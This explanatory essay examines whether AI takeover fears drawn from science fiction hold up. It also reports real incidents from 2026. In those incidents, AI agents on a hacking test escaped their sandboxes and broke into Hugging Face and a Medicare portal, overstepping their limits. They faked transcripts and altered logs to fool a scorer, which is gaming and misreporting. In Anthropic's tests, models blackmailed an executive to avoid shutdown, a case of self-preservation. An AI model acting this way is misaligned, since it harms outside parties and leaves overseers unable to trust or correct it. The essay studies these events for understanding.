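Many of the sceptical statements are about takeover as films depict it. When Severin Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AIs will become conscious and try to eliminate people, "like many movies". A researcher in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey was worried about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit, rather than about a rogue machine like HAL 9000 or Skynet. Neither answer rules out people losing control of an AI that has no malice toward them. Another of Field's respondents thought the top misconception was that people could always turn AIs off.

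Public statements can easily blur the difference between dismissing movie robots and dismissing superhuman AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a study group of AI researchers, contrasted reality with the movies and said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell read this as a claim that superhuman AI is impossible, and he called it an astonishing claim for AI researchers to make. But the statement literally refers only to robots, so it is unclear whether the study group also meant to dismiss a danger from software without a body.

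In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A researcher can consistently think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a takeover and that her colleagues should work on preventing one, much as the AAAI panel did in 2009. "Catastrophic" also covers more than takeovers, so the 77% includes people whose main concern is terrorists using capable chatbots.

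### Who has changed their mind

Hinton is the most prominent researcher to have reversed his position. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Shivaune Field reported that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it. His reasons were that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things", which is close to Bostrom's thesis, and that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He had been giving similar warnings since 2023.

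Christiano, who gave the lectures, has worked on keeping AI under control for years and was never a sceptic, but his view of the timing changed. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In Toronto he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. Wells (2026) writes in *Driverless* that by a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

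A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of his reasons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also cited work by METR, an independent evaluator. METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", published that month, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Both reasons count against the argument that the danger is too distant to worry about.

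Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. Critics often suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products sound powerful. That doesn't explain Christiano's position well, because he said developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take at least months. He admitted that few people agreed.

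Others inside the companies had spoken up in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These are individual views, and the surveys' questions differ too much to show how many ordinary researchers have moved toward them.

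Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. These numbers summarise somebody's judgement and are only as good as the reasons given for them, and the same is true of sceptics' numbers, such as LeCun's 2023 estimate of less than 1%. Waiting won't settle the matter quickly. If Christiano's 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that the year will pass without a takeover, so an uneventful year would be only slight evidence against him.

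## Is resemblance to science fiction a reason to disbelieve a warning?

Resemblance to science fiction is a poor reason to disbelieve a warning, though it is a reason to examine the warning more carefully and perhaps to trust it a little less at first. People would have made films about AI takeovers whether or not the danger was real, so the films are almost no evidence about it.

Some influential people still argue as though resemblance to science fiction were a reason to disbelieve a warning. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged American policymakers not to act on an imagined future that was "just not true — it's science fiction". He also argued that the feared scenarios had not materialised and that some companies wanted regulations that would favour them. People can check those separate arguments,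 and the words "science fiction" add nothing to them. Huang was more careful when he looked back on 2025, complaining about a "science fiction narrative" but admitting that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely, according to TechSpot.

Politicians have drawn opposite lessons from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and we can't tell from the novel which of them was right. In September, Hale's *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (2026) reported on American lawmakers who wanted guardrails on AI before the midterm elections. That same week, Vice President JD Vance told AI companies not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026).

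### Invented events are not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, gave the name "generalization from fictional evidence" to the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from things made up for a story. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461) traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. His 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, contains the full argument.

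Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated the films as precedents rather than prophecies. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack, but when he asked people to suppose that somebody built a very smart AI, they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were history. Unlike a historical event, Skynet's attack has no causes for a historian to find, because a screenwriter invented it.

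Sceptics can commit this fallacy too, though people usually accuse those who fear AI of it. Someone who dismisses a warning because "that's just *The Terminator*" is treating an invented war as evidence that no real one could happen. Yudkowsky also thought that starting with the film gave the sceptic an unfair advantage, because everyone else then had to begin by refuting the film.

He also objected to starting with a film because it picks out one future from an enormous number. He called the idea that AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick one out of 2<sup>100</sup>, which is about a million trillion trillion. After 98 bits, only four possibilities are left. Nearly all the work is in narrowing the possibilities to those four, and anyone who starts by asking whether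 *The Matrix* will come true has skipped it. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but it shows why a confident "no" establishes so little, since it rules out the capsules but no other way of losing control.

### What the existence of the films shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point precise. If advanced AI will turn out to be dangerous in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, someone in one of these worlds should put the chance of danger at 10% before looking at any evidence.

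Storytellers liked rebellious creations long before there were computers. Suppose, then, that people make takeover films in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 90% of the safe ones. That gives 90 dangerous worlds with films and 810 safe ones. Someone who learns that her world has such films now knows that she lives in one of these 900, of which 90 are dangerous, so the chance is still 10%:

P(danger | films) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1

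The existence of such films changes the chance of danger only if they are more common in one kind of world than in the other. They might be slightly more common in the dangerous worlds, because film-makers sometimes consult scientists, as Kubrick consulted Good. If 95% of the dangerous worlds had such films, the chance of danger would rise by half a point, to 10.5%. Somebody who had already read Good's paper should not make even that increase, because she would be counting his argument twice. The films would lower the chance only if they were less common in the dangerous worlds, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would be.

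Real inventions have often appeared in fiction first. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists flight, travel to the moon and nuclear weapons as examples. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, although his burned for days instead of exploding all at once. These cases show that a science-fiction plot can also be a real danger, but not that novelists can see the future. In an essay on science fiction's failed predictions, Westfahl (2009) attributes the successes to the law of averages, since a few of the genre's thousands of predictions were bound to be right.

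### The case for some suspicion

A better argument for suspicion is what Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called "good-story bias". If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, he argued, they should suspect themselves of overestimating the probability of scenarios that make a good story. He asked when anybody had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct without warning. Such a film "wouldn't be much fun to watch", though its scenario may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

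Bostrom was writing about intuitions, but a similar bias probably affects which warnings people hear. Westfahl notes that a seer who predicts that life will go on much as before is unlikely to get much attention. If exciting warnings spread further than dull ones, the public hears a biased sample of the warnings that experts make.

In a hypothetical example of how much this should matter, experts issue 100 dramatic warnings and 100 dull ones, and ten in each group are sound. Dramatic warnings spread easily, so 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones become famous. Dull warnings need good evidence to get noticed, so 50% of the sound ones become famous but only 10% of the unsound ones.

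| | Dramatic warnings | Dull warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 100 | 100 |
| Sound | 10 | 10 |
| Sound and famous | 9 | 5 |
| Unsound and famous | 72 | 9 |
| Share of famous warnings that are sound | 11% | 36% |

If nothing else is known about two famous warnings, a dramatic one therefore deserves less than a third as much trust as a dull one. But 11% of famous dramatic warnings are sound, slightly more than the 10% of all dramatic warnings. Fame is normally evidence that a warning is sound, and it is still evidence when the warning is dramatic, though very weak.

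The discount should be larger if people also invent dramatic warnings to get attention. With 190 unsound dramatic warnings instead of 90, the sound share of the famous ones would fall from 11% to about 6%. That is still far too high to ignore if the warning concerns the end of humanity. It is also only a starting point, and a reader who dismisses the warning because it sounds like a film never gets past it. If an investigation turned up evidence ten times as likely to appear when a warning is sound, the 6% would become 37% and the 11% would become 56%.

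Good-story bias may even be a reason to worry more. Bostrom advised moving probability from exciting scenarios to boring ones, and he thought this might raise the total risk. Suppose someone gives a robot war a 4% chance this century and a gradual, uneventful handover of power to AI a 1% chance. After correcting for the bias, she might change these to 1% and 5%. Her estimate for an AI takeover would then rise from 5% to 6%, even though she thinks a robot war is less likely.

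Another bias works in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky (2008) points out that people who have experienced only minor floods tend to treat those as the worst that can happen, and so build on the flood plain. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people may underestimate its risk too. There is no good way to tell which bias is stronger in a given person.

Westfahl proposed a bolder use of science fiction's failed predictions. He listed seven fallacies behind them and suggested that any current prediction that shared these fallacies was almost certainly wrong, and that a very different one was likely to be right. This test is better than a bare appeal to resemblance because it relies on a track record, but one of his own examples shows how risky it is. He counted as a failure a 1920s vision of huge solar power plants, with acres of panels that turned to face the sun, because he thought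 solar power made much more sense in small units on individual buildings. Solar farms very like the ones he dismissed now supply electricity in many countries.

### Where the fear comes from

Some critics object to the source of the fear. *Orga is not Mecha*, a paper on literal readings of fiction, traces the AI industry's talk of existential risk to fiction and calls the anxiety irrational because fiction is not science. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the industry has imposed.

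Either account could correctly explain where a belief came from without showing that the belief is false. If a woman expects a takeover only because she watched *The Matrix* at fourteen, learning this should return her to the estimate she would have made without the film, which in the example above was 10% rather than zero. Many people also have other reasons. Wiener, for example, argued from a program that played checkers.

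A warning that mentions a film may not be based on it. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* points out that experts, like the public, turn to fiction when they have few real cases to cite. Its example is the investor Ian Hogarth, who mentioned *Jurassic Park* in a *Financial Times* warning about AI but also compared AI development to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A critic who responds only to the film reference fails to address the virus comparison, which matters more.

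The writer Timothy B. Lee offers a more useful kind of suspicion. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he examines the devices that authors use to make their stories coherent and how well these fit real machine learning. This directs attention to particular steps in a forecast. A step that is there only because a plot would need it is weak, but the rest of the forecast may be sound.

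### What films get wrong

Takeover films distort four things in particular: the machine's motive, the speed of events, how visible the danger is, and the odds.

Machines in films usually hate people or want revenge. Someone who believes in the danger may therefore watch for hostility, and be alarmed by a rude chatbot but not by a polite system with access to the company's bank account. A sceptic may argue that machines can't hate and think this answers the whole concern. Eden found that critics often attacked film plots, and that some attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them.

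Events in films also move fast, because a story has about two hours to fill. Westfahl uses the term "Fallacy of Drama" for the assumption that great changes happen quickly, through one event or one person. His counterexample is the American attitude to unmarried couples living together, which went from strong disapproval in the 1950s to general acceptance in the 1970s without a leader or a decisive event. People who expect a takeover in a single night may relax each time a new model comes out and nothing happens. Sceptics who find that idea absurd, often with good reason, may ignore a slow transfer of decisions to AI that nobody votes on. But some real changes are fast, so a dramatic pace doesn't prove a forecast wrong.

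Films need a threat that the audience can see or hear, so they show red eyes, marching robots or at least a sinister voice. A believer who has learned to look for these signs may raise the alarm over a clumsy humanoid robot, while a sceptic may see no robots in the street and conclude that all is well. Both overlook who can still change the instructions of the software that runs the payroll or the power station.

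Films give people a fair chance of winning because there would be little suspense otherwise. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, lists the usual endings, in which the heroes confuse the computer with a paradox, teach it to love or blow it up. An article published by the IET, a British engineering institution, makes fun of the superintelligent machine that blows a fuse over a logical contradiction. These machines are beatable partly because a writer can't easily invent plans much cleverer than her own. Sceptics may conclude that a few brave engineers could deal with a rogue system. Believers may hope for a heroic resistance when they should be working on prevention, or they may overcorrect and imagine a machine that can do anything, an idea that also comes from fiction, in older stories about genies and gods.

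A fifth problem with every story is that its author has to decide what happens and can't write "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrated this with a hero who creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would read a whole novel like that, so novelists leave the uncertainty out. The many definite details can then make an unlikely future feel more likely.

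### Fiction as a thought experiment

Fiction is still useful for working out what would follow from an assumption. Philosophers and physicists also reason from imaginary cases, such as a runaway tram or a passenger on a beam of light, and the cases don't have to be real for the reasoning to be useful. Asimov used his Three Laws this way, and a reader can check his reasoning without believing in the robots. Eden thinks some science fiction has greatly improved understanding of AI's risks, and he recommends "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" over *The Terminator* because its disaster comes from carelessness with something powerful.

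Watching HAL 9000 in *2001*, a thoughtful viewer could work out Russell's point that a machine needs no emotions to resist being switched off. But the film can't show whether engineers would ever build such a machine, whether the machine would notice a chance to resist, or whether it would take that chance, because Kubrick could just as easily have filmed a HAL that let the crew disconnect it.

A story can show that an outcome is conceivable, or that a reassuring argument has a gap, but not how likely the outcome is. Yudkowsky and Soares use fiction heavily in their book, including an invented takeover that they present as only one example of how things might go, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, found their parables entertaining and plausible on the surface, but had difficulty assessing the speculative arguments the parables were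 meant to support. Readers can test such a story by changing one of the author's choices at a time. The argument may be strong if the ending survives most of the changes, but probably isn't if the ending depends on one convenient detail, such as a guard falling asleep.

Avoiding the use of fiction as evidence takes some discipline, even for people who know the danger. During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone told Yudkowsky that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to expect much from connecting brains to computers, since Tunç Blumenthal, the most technologically advanced character in one of his novels, wasn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that Blumenthal didn't exist and couldn't be evidence of anything. Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps because of what he expected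 of the technology and perhaps because the plot needed it.

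## Do real incidents with AI agents bear out the films?

The incidents of 2026 bear out one fear from the films, that machines might act against the wishes of the people running them, but little else in the plots. AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to touch in order to finish a task or pass a test. People stopped the largest break-in once they noticed it, but they took far too long to notice.

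### From a hacking test to Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it knows what safeguards they need. In July 2026 it was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and bring back hidden text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone.

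The sandboxes shared one internal service, which supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks turned this service into a message board on 8 July and used it to reach the internet. Two days later an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. By 11 July agents were running their own code on its servers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

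Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the company's account of the same events. Its AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They had first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company shut the agents out after two days, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it had told the police but did not know whose agents they were.

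Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, told a conference that staff had not realised their models had broken out again until Hugging Face's disclosure, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. On 20 July it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

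### "Skynet Day"

One reader commented under Hugging Face's announcement that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2". Another reasonably corrected it to *Terminator 3*, since Skynet in that film is software spread across the internet.

In an Associated Press article of 26 July, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026. They did not say who coined it, so it is hard to tell how many people were using it. They wrote that Skynet now looked more like a forecast than the speculation it had been in 1984, but that the Skynet of the films was "not at hand". They also mentioned the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door. That may be the better comparison, because the surprise in July was that something had got through a barrier.

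The story quoted Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. He had told his team to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, not on 22 July, which was the day after OpenAI's announcement. At least one record of the incident gets this wrong. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the break-in to 22 July. Graham's "first" also needs correcting. By most accounts, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, but the public didn't hear about it until September.

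### The film and the incident compared

| | *The Terminator* and its first sequel | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Defend the United States, then survive | Pass a hacking test |
| Motive | Sees people as a threat | Get past the test's automatic scorer |
| Awareness | Becomes self-aware | Some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised; no evidence about consciousness |
| Scale | One network fighting all of humanity | About 700 agents attacking one company, plus OpenAI's own network and a few outside accounts |
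| Harm | Three billion deaths | Stolen credentials and a limited amount of private data |
| Ending | Nuclear war, then a long resistance | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI stopped the tests |

The agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could fool it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) had written that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt reports that within four hours of starting the message board, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating.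 OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

This is much closer to the bottle factory than to Skynet. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group, a small real example of instrumental convergence. Self-preservation was hard to find. The agents recruited "sacrificial" members, who ended their own runs early so that the rest could see how the scorer reacted. Skynet would not have done this, but it doesn't refute Russell's argument that a capable agent has reason to stay switched on, because the sacrifices served a goal the group was still pursuing. The best-known case of an AI trying to save itself, blackmail by Anthropic's Claude, took place in a staged test.

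Early reports also made the agents sound more innocent than they were. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI did not know it was hacking, but the reasoning OpenAI published in August shows that at least some agents did. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others left the message board, and one of them called the hacking "clearly unethical". This doesn't establish whether the agents were conscious, but a system can evidently recognise a rule and still break it.

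They also did a lot to hide their cheating. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Greenblatt reports that these were easily spotted trials and that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the scorer. That is reassuring about their motive, but a person checking the same transcripts could also have been fooled. The agents also altered some logs of their actions, though the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts. This tampering is the closest the agents came to a film plot, because people rely on such records to see what agents have done.

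### Nineteen cases and a Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack was the largest in a series of incidents. In early September, Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* described how OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language coding wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known about this for weeks and said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared.

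OpenAI then began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one of the first six, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient". The phrase would suit Radius, the robot in Čapek's play. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

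Nineteen cases can't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose what to publish and outsiders don't know how many runs went well. A company that publishes nothing also looks safer than one that publishes a lot. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered these events, so the public depends on companies to disclose them voluntarily.

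In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The AI Incident Database records that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. It dates the incident to 18 June, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also gives June, but *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives 18 July. The portal held combined figures on health spending rather than patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

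Albanese objected most to OpenAI's delay, saying the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He also described the case in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been affected. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that show there were delays in Canberra too.

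### Loss of control, or poor security?

Altman first called the Hugging Face attack "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Five weeks later, OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot" and writing about the possibility of losing control. People still disagree about which description fits better.

Much of the evidence supports the security reading. OpenAI connected supposedly isolated sandboxes to a shared service, ran models with reduced safeguards and did not monitor their reasoning during the test. Some of the tasks it set may also have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. At Anthropic, three cases of models hacking outside companies were traced to a contractor, Irregular, which had wrongly left internet access open. IT Pro's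 *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* found that the companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard. Engineers know how to fix such problems. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

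OpenAI calculated those figures afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold drop leaves some risk when a company runs thousands of agents, since a single agent started the message board. The monitoring also relies on models writing down their reasoning, and OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune. If that continues, a fix that works on this year's models may not work on next year's.

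Whether people lost control depends on what counts as being able to stop a system. OpenAI never lost control in the sense that it could have ended the tests at any time, and the published accounts don't describe agents fighting to keep them going. But for eleven days after the message board reappeared, the people who could have stopped the agents didn't know that they needed to. Wiener warned in 1960 that an off switch is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for heads of corporate security, points out that no human directed the attack, so even people who see the incident as a security matter can't treat it as an ordinary break-in.

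Both readings are partly right. Temporary loss of control has already happened, though ordinary engineering would probably have prevented it in this case. A takeover would be a much larger step. It would require agents that kept acting after people tried to stop them and had enough power for that to matter.

### What people saw through the film

People who heard the name Skynet quickly understood that no human was giving the orders, which the term "security incident" does not convey. The name also brought the question of who controls AI to people who would never read a technical report. National Public Radio was still discussing the subject in September, when Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) said in *Cineplexity* that films about killer AI feel "more real than ever". The incident may also have added to the worry that pollsters recorded that month.

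But a film needs a single moment when the machine turns against people, and the name "Skynet Day" gave that kind of moment to events that had taken almost ten weeks. Agents left their first message for each other on 12 May. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not recognize the significance of this. They had the message board's host rebuilt, which wiped the board, and then restarted the tests. An account that starts on 22 July leaves out the weeks when people could most easily have stopped what was happening.

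The comparison with Skynet, the villain of its film, also drew attention away from the OpenAI staff who chose which safeguards to leave out. It also led the Associated Press to move from cheating on a test to Israel's use of AI to suggest military targets. That subject is important but different, because the Israeli military says human analysts check those suggestions.

Judging incidents by their resemblance to films understates the importance of the Medicare breach most. An agent got into a statistics portal while researching medicine spending, which is little like a film plot. But nobody had given the agent a hacking test to pass, so its behaviour is harder to explain away than that of the agents that reminded people of Skynet.

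## Can takeover stories change how AI systems behave?

What people write about AI can change how AI systems behave, at least in tests. When researchers removed most text about AI from a small language model's training data, the model chose harmful actions less often, and adding accounts of well-behaved AI helped much more. But nobody has yet tested takeover fiction separately from other writing about AI, so films and novels may account for much of the harmful effect or very little of it.

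### How a model learns what an AI is like

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large body of text by predicting what comes next. To predict well, it needs some grasp of the characters in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what he might do about it. By the end of pretraining, the model can imitate many characters, both human and machine.

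Developers then train the model further, a stage called post-training, to make it a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think this mostly selects and refines a character that the model could already imitate. Because the assistant is an AI, the model also draws on descriptions of AIs in its training text, and the researchers name the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models. The first chatbots had few other examples to draw on. *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that their training text contained plenty of fictional robots, but none that behaved as the developers wanted.

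This theory explains an odd result. Researchers trained models to secretly put security holes into code that users had asked for, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, even though nothing in the code was about world domination. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably malicious in other ways too, and the models seem to have learned to play that sort of character. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, since the model was then just following the request.

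In another example, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants only to make paperclips is a stock figure in writing about misalignment, and the model was evidently familiar with it. Anthropic is very unlikely to have rewarded Claude for wanting to make paperclips. But the researchers' words already implied that the model had a secret goal, so its answer doesn't show that it had one beforehand.

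*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic study of a model's internal activity while it answered questions about itself. One of the most active concepts was an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. This too is weaker evidence than it seems, because the concept could also be active while a model denies being such an AI.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models would behave when they faced a shutdown. *'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how the researchers invented a company called Summit Bridge and gave Claude control of its email. Claude found a message about plans to shut it down, along with others revealing that an executive was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he called off the shutdown.

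Other companies' models also used blackmail. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a deliberately extreme version of the test, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers set out to provoke rare behaviour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that they removed the ethical options, or steered the model towards a particular act, and that Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in practice. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. The scenario therefore had a guilty secret, a deadline and a threatened machine, much like a thriller,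 and a model trained on many thrillers could have continued it as one.

The Next Web (2026) argues that if an AI sends an executive a threatening letter, it makes no difference to him whether the AI was genuinely trying to preserve itself or perfectly imitating self-preservation.

### *Teaching Claude Why*

In May 2026 Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, published Anthropic's attempt to explain the blackmail and to stop it. They had started with three hypotheses:

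- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- The behaviour had spilled over from other training, such as the training that makes models more capable.
- The safety training had gaps, and in a situation it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the AI didn't use tools such as email. They think Claude treated the Summit Bridge emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

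Some of their evidence came from a different test, in which an AI had the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a randomly chosen name than when they called it Claude. The model apparently stayed closer to the character Anthropic had trained when it had its own name. But it still misbehaved often as Claude, so departing from that character can't fully explain the misbehavior.

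The researchers then tried to change how a model expects AIs to behave. They used a language model to write openly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as a hundred novels. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

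A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That drop reflects the documents as well as the stories. In a comparison that comes closer to measuring the effect of stories alone, adding about 12,000 of them to a set of documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories simply showed an AI calmly handling a difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts.

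Good stories can make a model behave better, but this doesn't show that bad stories had made it worse, because the researchers never took the bad ones out. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that Claude had "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Anthropic was more confident on X, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Rogelberg reported. That post didn't mention the gaps in safety training, which were Anthropic's own responsibility and which the researchers considered the main cause.

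The researchers also nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests without stories, by training Claude on only 3 million tokens of chats in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The stories may therefore have worked partly because they gave reasons, not only because they supplied a better role model.

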